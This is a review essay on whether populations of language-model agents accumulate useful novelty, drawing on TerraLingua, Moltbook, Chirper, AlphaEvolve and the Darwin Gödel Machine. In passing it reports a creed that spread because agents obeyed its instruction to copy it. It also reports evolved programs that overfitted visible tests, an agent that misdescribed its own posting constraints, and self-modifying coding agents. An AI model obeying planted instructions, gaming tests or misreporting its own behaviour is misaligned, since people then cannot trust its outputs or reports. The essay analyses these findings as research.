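The greeting got the top score because there was nothing to compare it with. The judge also ignored other artifacts from the same step, so several agents could have written the same greeting at step 0 and all received a 5. The energy hub couldn't transfer anything, because artifacts in TerraLingua are only text. The score measures how new an idea sounds, so an idea can score well without working.

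These easy early points make conditions hard to compare. Suppose every run begins with four highly novel artifacts and never produces another. Those four would be 1% of the output of a population that writes 400 artifacts, but only 0.2% if it writes 2,000. The high share of novel artifacts among populations with plentiful food could therefore be another effect of dying early. The creative populations died even earlier and had a low share, but this is only slight evidence against that explanation because the share represents so few artifacts. These populations had almost no children, so five runs would have contained about 100 agents and 960 artifacts. A share of 0.19% would then be about two artifacts, or a few more if the percentage includes edited versions.

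The judge also had to give zero to any artifact with the same theme or purpose as an earlier one, so even a much better survival guide would score zero. The many zeros show that new kinds of artifact were rare, but agents may still have been improving the old kinds.

The agents never saw their scores, so they couldn't write to please the judge, and these scores avoid the problem with ASAL's. Averaging five scores also reduces random variation, but it can't correct a bias that all five share. To correct that, researchers would need to compare the scores with human ones. The March paper mentions such a comparison among its methods but gives no results, so the accuracy of both the novelty scores and the lineages is unknown.

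### Whether anything was still growing

The Cognizant researchers argue that open-ended culture needs persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity as well as novelty. This is a sensible standard, since random text would fail it. But most of their evidence is totals and averages for whole runs. A population that produced all its new ideas in the first 50 steps could have the same average novelty as one still producing them at step 3,000. The paper doesn't plot novelty over time, even though every artifact has a score and a creation date.

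The TerraLingua paper plots complexity over time in an appendix. The complexity score combines four properties of a text: its size after compression, the rarity of its words, how improbable it is under an older language model (GPT-2), and how deeply its sentences are nested. Where agents could reuse artifacts, the researchers report "sustained growth or stabilization at higher complexity levels". Of these two outcomes, only sustained growth would support the claim that the system is open-ended.

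The average score could also rise because low-scoring populations die out, even if no artifact becomes more complex. If one population scores 0.5 and another scores 0.7, their average is 0.6 until the first dies out, and 0.7 afterward. The appendix also plots individual runs, which makes this error easier to spot. Later generations could also raise the score just by mentioning one another, because agents gave their descendants names like "offspring15_child4_4" and the measure gives the maximum rarity to any word that doesn't appear in Wikipedia.

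By contrast, the 500-token limit restricts how elaborate a single artifact can become, though a group of artifacts that refer to one another could be more elaborate. Agents did write guides that summarised several other artifacts, but the complexity score measures each artifact separately.

The populations in the creativity results produced the most complex artifacts but barely had a second generation, so a high complexity score doesn't require accumulation over generations. The underlying model had learned to write elaborate text before the simulation began.

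The same is true of the political documents that the researchers consider the most advanced artifacts. In one run, agents wrote commands and manifestos for freedom after step 2,600. But in another, an agent demanded obedience from everyone at step 0, and its opponents had a founding charter by step 29. The agents didn't need a long political history to write the charter, because the model's training data contained many charters. Cultural norms also appeared more often per community when artifacts were unreadable than in any other condition.

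In the March experiments, nearly everything the agents read came from the same frozen model. They also had little to discover beyond the location of food and the behaviour of other agents. The researchers suggest adding artifacts that can change the simulated world, such as tools or working code. Agents could then discover things that neither the model nor the designers had predicted, and an artifact that didn't work would have visible consequences.

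The experiments are good evidence that agents reuse and extend one another's writing when they can read it. The only evidence that useful inventions accumulated is a few examples, and the paper has no measurement that could show inventions arriving faster.

### Longer runs and stronger models

Cognizant opened a version of TerraLingua to the public in July 2026. Users can add their own artifacts to the world, as well as agents that run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. This version is therefore not self-contained, and its output could become more complex because of a better model or a new idea from a person.

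Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) reports that in the first week, one family line lasted 117 generations and another wrote nearly 6,000 poems, including haiku, sonnets and limericks, all forms that people had already invented. One agent wrote a creed that told every reader to copy it into all their artifacts, and it spread to 587 artifacts and 128 agents. The creed would score very highly on a simple measure of persistence, although it may have spread only because agents followed its instruction.

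Cognizant also planted a parody of a religious text, with six commandments about ranking well in search results. Agents expanded it to more than 2,550 numbered practices before a hostile faction destroyed 98.6% of the accumulated scripture. Extrapolating from the growth phase would have given a badly wrong forecast. Cognizant chose these stories because they were remarkable, and it gives no figures for how the rate of novelty changed.

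Another company, Emergence AI, runs simulations that last for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with more than 120 tools, internet access, and live news and weather. These agents have far more to discover than those in the March experiments, but they too keep receiving novelty from outside. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* compares five worlds of ten agents each, which differed only in their underlying model. This could help separate the effect of the model from that of the society, but with only one world per model, any difference could be due to chance.

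Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) reports that Emergence's agents developed their own jargon by using familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, adds that this happened less when agents with different underlying models shared a world. Agents that run on the same model may reinforce one another's habits. New meanings are a kind of novelty, which the Tokyo list would classify as semantic evolution. Researchers could test whether they are adaptive by comparing how well agents cooperate when they use the jargon and when they have to use ordinary English.

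Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, used a much simpler system. Three agents with no memory between turns could send messages and edit a shared store of text that gradually decayed. The agents cooperated, developed ways to manage the storage and produced a culture that, according to Jones and Hauert, kept changing instead of settling down. Text that nobody maintains eventually disappears in this system, so persistence is more informative than it is in TerraLingua. But agents might maintain text out of habit, as they did with the creed, so its survival would not prove that it was useful.

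## Moltbook: a social network of deployed AI agents

Thousands of people have set up their own agents and let them use Moltbook, a public website, whereas in the March experiments on TerraLingua the researchers wrote every agent's instructions.

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that its members are AI agents. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, where other agents comment and vote posts up or down. Every agent has a human owner, who writes its instructions and can give it reading material, tools and a personality. The agent then visits the site by itself, often on a timer, but the owner can change its set-up at any point.

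*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected from the launch to 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October the site still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day. Meta had agreed on 10 March to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

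It isn't always clear whether a person or an agent wrote a Moltbook post. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* describes an early security hole that exposed the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Anyone could post as any of them until the site went offline, fixed the hole and replaced the keys. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* explains that people staged a widely shared post in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents.

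Most of those agents were inactive. De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had ever posted or commented. They also found that spam bots had left about 10 million comments on fewer than 1% of posts. These made up roughly half of the comments in their dataset.

### Human-like statistics

After removing the flooded posts, De Marzo and colleagues found many patterns familiar from human sites. A few posts and submolts get most of the attention, and a ten-hour-old post receives comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. The clearest difference is in voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. The researchers ruled out four explanations, including that controversial posts attract comments instead of votes, but the cause is still unknown.

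These patterns are poor evidence of novelty, because copying can produce them. De Marzo and colleagues think they arise because agents follow majorities and gather around content that is already popular, much as a colour in the urn model becomes common by coming up early. A population that kept discussing the same few ideas could produce them too. Some of the patterns also didn't last. The number of comments per post followed a simple power law during the launch, but a different curve fitted better over the full eight months.

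### A stable average

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined what the agents wrote in the site's first few weeks. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two posts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

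Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each day's posts. After the initial burst of activity, these daily averages were almost the same, with a similarity close to 1, but individual posts from different days were usually quite dissimilar. The researchers also measured how similar each post was to its ten closest matches from the same day, and this similarity did not increase after the first three days. They concluded that the society had reached a dynamic equilibrium, with a stable centre and varied content around it.

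Varied content isn't necessarily new, though. If half of a site's posts each day were about cats and half were about taxes, we could represent the two topics by the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every day's average would be (0.5, 0.5), so the similarity between days would be 1, while two posts from different days would have an average similarity of 0.5. With a hundred unrelated topics in equal shares, the average similarity between posts would fall to 0.01, but the similarity between days would still be 1. The agents could get these same scores by reposting the previous day's posts word for word.

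Li and colleagues have better evidence that the wording kept changing. They tracked phrases of one to five words and calculated a daily birth rate, the number of phrases appearing for the first time divided by the number in circulation. The rate fell steeply after the launch, which was inevitable because every phrase is new on the first day. It then settled above zero, while old phrases kept disappearing. But a language model can write about one subject for a very long time without repeating its five-word phrases, so this turnover may be only variation in Banzhaf's sense.

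The agents also seemed to learn little from one another. Li and colleagues took ten posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten were more similar to those that had scored well than to those that had scored badly. The agents moved towards their popular posts no more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the scores. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either. This is a bad sign for accumulation, because agents can't build on good ideas they ignore. However, an agent that learned a programming trick from another but kept posting about its usual subjects would probably show no change on these measures.

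### Agents that narrow with age

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gathered 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to 15 June, then analysed the 30,076 agents that had written at least ten times, at regular intervals and without long breaks. Regular timing suggests that a program was posting, but it can't prove who wrote the text.

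They looked for semantic collapse, the narrowing over time of the range of meanings in AI-generated text. Their measures use cosine distance, d, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Identical texts are 0 apart, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart.

The first measure is the diversity of what one agent writes in one week:

D_within = 1 − (nR² − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of texts and R is the length of their average embedding. Each embedding has length 1, so R is close to 1 if the texts are all alike and smaller if they point in different directions. The formula gives the average distance between two different texts by the same agent. For example, if an agent writes the same thing twice and then something at right angles to it, the three distances are 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. The formula gives the same answer, since R² is 5/9.

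The second measure is the agent's distance from its peers:

D_peers = (1/5n) Σₓ Σᵧ d(x, y),

where x runs over the agent's texts for the week, and y runs over the five nearest texts by five other agents. An agent that writes only about slugs would have a low score on the first measure and probably a high one on the second.

| Measure | Moltbook agents | Reddit users | Change per week over an agent's first four weeks |
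|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of own writing | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.013 |
| Distance from peers | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.002 |

Neither measure fell among the Reddit users. But the gap between agents and people, at 0.30, is much larger than the agents' decline. An agent's diversity falls by 0.013 a week, or about 0.04 between its first week and its fourth, so most of the narrowness was there from the start. The figure of 0.49 describes only agents that stayed active for at least eight weeks. Among all 30,076 regular agents, the median in the first week was 0.17.

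The comparison with Reddit is rough because the researchers didn't match the two groups by topic. An agent whose owner has told it to discuss financial markets will look narrow compared with a person who posts about football, cooking and divorce.

The decline might have come from changes on the site, such as owners switching to a new underlying model. To check this, Lai and colleagues compared agents of different ages in the same week. Older agents were again less diverse, by 0.010 for each week of age, so ageing seems to contribute to the decline. Older and younger agents also differed slightly in their distance from peers, but that difference could be due to chance.

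Of the 2,612 agents tracked for at least four weeks, 65% became less diverse, but only 45% moved closer to their peers. There is reasonable evidence that a typical agent repeats itself more as it gets older, but much weaker evidence that agents are becoming more alike.

Some agents stayed well above the rest. Lai and colleagues ranked all the agents active in each week and gave each agent its median rank. On both main measures, 3,818 agents (12.7%) came in the top fifth. This percentage measures only how far the two top fifths overlap, because a fifth of the agents must come in the top fifth on any measure, even in a population that is collapsing.

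Only 365 of these agents had a record of at least four weeks, and 294 of those showed no significant fall in rank. But an agent can keep its rank while its diversity falls, if everyone else's falls just as fast. The ranking does reflect lasting differences between agents, since 61 agents were in the top quarter on both measures in every week of their records, and chance would have produced about one.

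### How both studies can be right

| | Li and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About the first three weeks | 27 January to 15 June |
| Unit | All posts on a given day | The same agents, week after week |
| Main measures | Similarity between daily averages and between posts from different days | Diversity within each agent's writing and distance from its nearest peers |

A population's average diversity can hold steady while each agent's diversity declines. If every agent starts with a diversity of 0.500, loses 0.013 a week and is replaced by a new agent after four weeks, the population always contains agents at 0.500, 0.487, 0.474 and 0.461, and the average stays at about 0.48. Many new agents were joining Moltbook when Li and colleagues collected their data. Almost none join now, so new agents can no longer keep the average up.

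Agents of every age became more diverse together after early April, although we might have expected the whole population to narrow. The rise may be an artefact of missing posts, because Lai and colleagues changed how they collected posts at the same time and from then on could recover only those still online in June, about 59% of the total.

Each agent's posts can also become less diverse while the population's don't, if each agent settles on a different subject. Li and colleagues compared the average of an agent's earlier posts with the average of its later ones and found little drift, especially among the most active agents. This doesn't rule out a loss of diversity, because an agent that merely stopped digressing would keep the same average.

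The two studies come closest to disagreeing directly on whether posts are getting nearer to their neighbours. Li and colleagues found no decrease in distance after the first three days, while Lai and colleagues found a decrease of about 0.002 a week. Over three weeks that adds up to less than 0.01, which would be easy to miss. The early decrease that Li and colleagues found may only reflect the site's growth, because a post's nearest neighbours get closer when there are more posts to choose from. Lai and colleagues therefore capped the number of texts they compared each week at 250,000.

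### What the owners put in

Lai and colleagues also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner had long conversations with his agent about books that had influenced him, which he described as giving it "a library card". An artist gave his agent material on theology, an invented religion and slug biology, and advised other owners to use material "that is not about AI". A third owner told his agent to focus on whether people could afford food, then widened its subject to finance when he noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff".

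Among owners who had changed their agent's set-up, 39% of those with more diverse agents had most recently altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of those with less diverse agents. Owners of the more diverse agents didn't change their set-ups any more often than other owners.

We therefore can't credit the population with the sustained novelty of these agents. An agent whose owner gives it material on slug biology will sound unlike its peers even if it adds nothing, and when the material runs out, the owner can give it another subject. The agents' posts could keep changing indefinitely this way, so their novelty alone doesn't show whether the agents have invented anything.

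The agents may still contribute something. The artist said his agent had developed themes he had "never explicitly told it". But Moltbook doesn't record which posts an owner wrote or edited, and the agents' accounts aren't reliable. One agent told the researchers it couldn't post replies without its owner's approval, but its owner said it posted and replied automatically every three hours. Researchers would need to control for human input to find out how much the agents add.

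The interviews can't establish that the owners' habits caused the novelty, either. Lai and colleagues chose which owners to interview partly by how novel their agents were, and a better underlying model might explain some of the difference in novelty.

Novel agents may also have made other agents' posts more diverse. In weeks when a submolt had one percentage point more novel agents than usual, the posts by its other agents were about 0.3% more diverse. The relationship was positive in all six versions of the analysis but statistically significant in only two. A shared event, such as a big news story, could have caused it by affecting both groups. Even if the effect is real, it may just be owners' ideas spreading to other people's agents.

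### What text distance leaves out

The distance between texts' embeddings doesn't measure how useful or complex the texts are. Correcting one digit in a broken program may fix it while hardly changing its embedding, and a page of gibberish may be far from everything else on the site. Lai and colleagues excluded texts in non-Latin scripts from their comparison with human writing because the script alone made them look distant.

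A fall in diversity can also be an improvement. An agent that specializes will write about fewer things, and perhaps write about them better. One owner said he valued consistency in agents, so a more varied agent would have been worse for his purposes.

Embeddings may miss differences in complexity. A short summary of a constitution should have an embedding close to that of the constitution itself, although the constitution is far more elaborate. The Moltbook measurements are evidence about the range of things agents write about, but they can't show whether useful novelty is accumulating, let alone speeding up.

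### A year on Chirper.ai

An older site, Chirper.ai, provides a longer record with less human involvement. The owner writes a short backstory for an agent, and the platform then runs the agent without further instructions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

The agents' posts became less like their backstories over time. The similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold in a year, and it also rose among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Software for detecting AI-generated text recognised the posts more easily over time.

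This seems to conflict with the finding that Moltbook's agents hardly influence one another, but an influence too weak to detect in three weeks could become obvious in a year. The rise in similarity may also have a different cause. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses another Moltbook dataset, describes the platform as running its agents on a pool of language models. A change in that pool could have made everyone's posts more alike even if the agents ignored one another.

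Hashemi and Macy also found topics with little connection to the backstories, such as AI rights and the theory that we live in a simulation, and they describe these discussions as completely novel. The discussions were new compared with the backstories, but people had been discussing both ideas for years, and the agents could search the web. The posts covered 89 topics and the backstories 46, which isn't surprising because there were more than 200 posts for every backstory. These totals also can't show whether new topics were still appearing at the end of the year.

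### Conversations with no outside input

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had neither owners nor web access. They had three copies of a language model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no task, and ran this three times with each of five models.

The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving away from where it had started. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.19 away from the first ten. This doesn't prove that the conversations had narrowed, because they could keep reaching new meanings without moving farther from the start. Kong and colleagues also measured the range of meanings the agents expressed within a fixed amount of text. This range fell by 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while human discussions of matching topics on Reddit scored 0.31 higher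 than the models. As on Moltbook, the gap between the models and people was much larger than the decline.

The vocabulary in these conversations kept growing while the meaning hardly changed, which is also a reason to be cautious about Moltbook's constant supply of new phrases.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, and none reliably restored a broad and coherent range of meanings.

| Remedy | Result |
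|---|---|
| Making one model's choice of words as random as possible | Its vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its distance from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02 |
| Mixing models from different families | No reliable improvement |
| Cutting a model's tendency to agree with others by 58% | No reliable improvement |
| Inserting random noise every 30 rounds | No reliable improvement |
| Training a model to be more diverse | Separate runs became more different, because each repeated its own nonsense |

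The last result confirms that gibberish can raise a diversity score. Most of these tests lasted 200 rounds, with three runs for each model and setting, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

A single model talking to itself showed the same early movement followed by a slowdown, so the agents' influence on one another can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model tends to reuse whatever is already common in the conversation, which makes it even more common. In a small Llama 3 model, they found that internal components that copy earlier sequences became somewhat more active as the conversation went on. This fits their explanation, which they present only as a candidate.

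Adding people seems to help AI networks stay creative and diverse. Lai and colleagues describe an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues that involved 879 people and 996 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI-only networks started out creative but became less diverse with each round. Networks that mixed people with AI stayed creative and had the highest diversity. This is stronger evidence for the value of human input than the interviews with Moltbook owners, because the researchers decided which networks contained people.

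### What would count against a general tendency to collapse

The most direct counter-evidence would be a closed population, with a fixed underlying model and no new material from people, that kept its range of meanings for much longer than 1,000 rounds. The result would have to hold across several runs and several models, and someone would have to read the text to check that the diversity wasn't just nonsense.

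Some Moltbook data already count against a universal tendency to collapse. Among the agents that Lai and colleagues followed for at least four weeks, 7% became significantly more diverse, and more moved significantly away from their peers (14%) than towards them (8%). The agents' owners may have caused these changes, so the data give reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable on a site with human input, but no reason to doubt that it happens without human input.

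Kong and colleagues' agents also could respond only to text from the same conversation. Agents that run programs or experiments get results that no language model wrote, and a surprising result can force them to change the subject. If closed populations stayed varied when they had something to investigate but not when they only talked, the collapse would be a property of aimless conversation rather than of agent populations in general.

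## Agents that write code and do research

Agents that write programs or prove theorems get outside feedback, which Kong and colleagues' conversations lacked. A program runs or fails regardless of the model's prediction, and a computer can check a proof line by line. These agents therefore provide the strongest evidence that AI can produce useful novelty.

Agents that write code and do research can improve through better underlying models, more computing power, or building on one another's work. Only the last is evidence about a population, because a lone agent would also improve with a better model or more computing power.

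### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs to solve a problem that a person has set. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. The person writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier ones, plus a few others as inspiration.
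2. A language model reads these programs and their scores, and proposes changes to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve adds the new program and its score to the database, which favours high scores but also preserves variety.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with four rows and four columns. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to do it in 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The reduction compounds because larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of splitting give about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

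Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Google also uses some of the programs AlphaEvolve wrote. One schedules jobs in data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another sped up an operation used in training Gemini, the model that runs AlphaEvolve, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve therefore helped to improve its own underlying model, but only slightly, since it would take 69 successive reductions of 1% to halve the training time.

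Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to measure their effect. One version always gave the language model the original starting program instead of the improved ones in the database. This version did significantly worse on both problems they tested, with the same computing budget, which is direct evidence that building on earlier programs helps. The search program for matrix multiplication, for example, needed 15 successive changes. On the matrix problem, a version that used only a small language model also did worse, so AlphaEvolve's success also depends on the underlying model.

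### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the programs improve but the system that writes them stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

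A run starts with one agent, made up of a frozen language model and code that gives the model two tools, a command line and a file editor. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

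After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents invented more precise ways to edit files and learned to attempt a task several times, then have a model choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

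Zhang and colleagues then put other language models into the first agent and the best evolved one.

| Underlying model | First agent's SWE-bench score | Best evolved agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Switching the first agent to the newer Claude model did not improve its score, but the evolved code tripled the score with that model. A better model therefore can't explain the gain, although the evolved code helped much less with o3-mini.

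Two further comparisons suggest that the agents depended on earlier agents' work to keep improving. When the first agent wrote all the modifications, so that improved agents never modified themselves, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Of the systems in this section, the Darwin Gödel Machine gives the clearest evidence of useful novelty accumulating in a population of agents.

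The result is much weaker evidence that the accumulation will continue or speed up. A run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would keep improving. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never changed. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software gets better at improving itself. This is plausible, since both are coding tasks, but a benchmark score doesn't directly measure how well an agent improves itself.

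### Successors in 2026

By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists other results from the system's first year. AlphaEvolve cut one type of error in reading DNA by 30% and suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. It also improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids. The network now finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.

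These are useful inventions in very different fields, but Google DeepMind selected them and doesn't report how often the system failed. The list also doesn't show whether successes were becoming more frequent. Most also look like wide growth in Borg and colleagues' sense, since nothing suggests that the work on electricity grids built on the work on DNA.

Other groups have reproduced the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's models.

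The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's promise from all of its descendants. This could help because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which writes new tools for itself while working on a task.

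Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) goes too far in calling the resulting systems "fully open-ended". Taylor argued that fixed rules can prevent open-ended evolution, and Hyperagents remove one such rule, but removing one possible cause of stalling doesn't show that a system will never stall. Only long runs could provide evidence of that.

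### What changes during a run

A rising best score doesn't show whether a system is still inventing things. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each lasting 100 iterations, on six mathematical and ten programming problems.

The typical run made a big improvement and then stopped improving. Its best program was only about six changes from the starting program on mathematics problems and four on programming problems, so most iterations contributed nothing to the final result. On the programming problems, the typical run found its best program by about the halfway point.

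The most common type of change was adjusting a number, such as the size of a search step, which is only variation in Banzhaf's terms. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers. They took programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimiser to try 24 settings of their numbers without changing their structure. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the entire run, which suggests that on mathematical problems the later iterations achieved little that tuning an earlier program couldn't.

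The runs also repeated old code. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted. This share grew in 118 of the 121 runs, although some growth was to be expected because deleted lines accumulated. Constant change was a poor sign of continuing novelty, as it was in the NK landscapes where populations returned to old genomes.

Automatic tests make usefulness easier to measure, but agents can exploit their flaws, so even measured improvements are not always real. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore the programs on some programming problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs had improved on the visible test but not at the task itself.

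These runs were short, whereas AlphaEvolve typically draws thousands of samples from its models. The runs are good evidence that this kind of search often stalls within 100 iterations, but weaker evidence about what longer searches with stronger models can do.

### Novel solutions that don't win

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether novelty leads to better results. Agents were given ten problems from Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. Each run allowed up to eight hours and ten complete attempts. The agents ran on GPT-5 or Qwen3-32B, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

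Bhushan and colleagues measured two kinds of novelty on a scale from 0 to 4. One compares an attempt with the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run. The other compares it with what people had tried, using between 877 and 3,747 public solutions per problem. They measured usefulness separately as

impact = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀),

where S is the attempt's score, S₀ is the score of a sample entry and S₁ is the best human score. If the sample entry scores 0.5 and the best person scores 0.9, an attempt that scores 0.8 has an impact of 0.75.

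GPT-5 judged the novelty. To check its judgments, three people rated 300 attempts for novelty relative to the agent's earlier work, and their ratings correlated with GPT-5's at 0.73. TerraLingua's published results don't include such a check.

| Who wrote the solutions | Average novelty relative to public human solutions |
|---|---|
| Bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Gold medallists | 0.74 |
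| Qwen3-32B agents | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| GPT-5 agents | 1.42 |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as the gold medallists', but only 17 of its 80 runs reached medal level. Random oddity doesn't seem to explain the high novelty. Bhushan and colleagues also scored solutions against the wrong problem, which should make them look as irrelevant as possible, and the average score was 2.39.

Within a run, agents kept improving their results while their attempts became more and more similar to their earlier ones. People showed the same pattern, but their novelty fell more slowly. Changes in novelty from one attempt to the next had almost no correlation with changes in impact (−0.02 for GPT-5). In one run, an agent found an unusual way to identify diseases in cassava leaves, then refined it without useful progress, getting the same accuracy six times in a row.

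The comparison with medallists counts less against the agents than it seems to, because the medal-winning solutions came from people who entered after the competition had closed and could read everyone else's published work. Borrowing from that work would make their solutions better but also less novel by this measure. Each agent worked alone and could learn only from its own attempts. The study therefore doesn't test whether agents can accumulate useful ideas as a group, but it does show that a high novelty score is poor evidence that they are doing so.

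### Progress on open problems

Solving a problem that has defeated mathematicians is better evidence of new knowledge than a high novelty score. According to Bhushan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaEvolve has also improved the known lower bounds on some Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network can get before a certain pattern must appear in it.

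AI can therefore help to produce major new knowledge. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, that AI methods mostly recombined known ideas or explored within an existing framework, and that changing the framework remained elusive. The survey predates OpenAI's report and classified methods largely by what they were expected to achieve.

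OpenAI's results are much better evidence about its model than about populations of agents. A list of solved problems can't show whether agents build on one another's discoveries or whether the discoveries are becoming more frequent.

### Is research speeding up?

The best evidence of a rising rate comes from measurements of AI development. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for METR's time horizon up to August 2025. The last row of the table gives the pace after Time Horizon 1.1, METR's 2026 update of its tasks.

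| Period | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| After METR's 2026 update | About 110 days | About 10 times |

The doubling time has roughly halved, which means growth has been faster than exponential, but the comparison is approximate because METR also changed its tasks. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A time horizon describes a model, so its growth could come entirely from better training and more computing power.

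METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring a feedback loop. METR used an index of benchmark results to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

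The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

Companies also use computing power to run experiments, however, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this cuts AI's share to less than half. In one model he uses,

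progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

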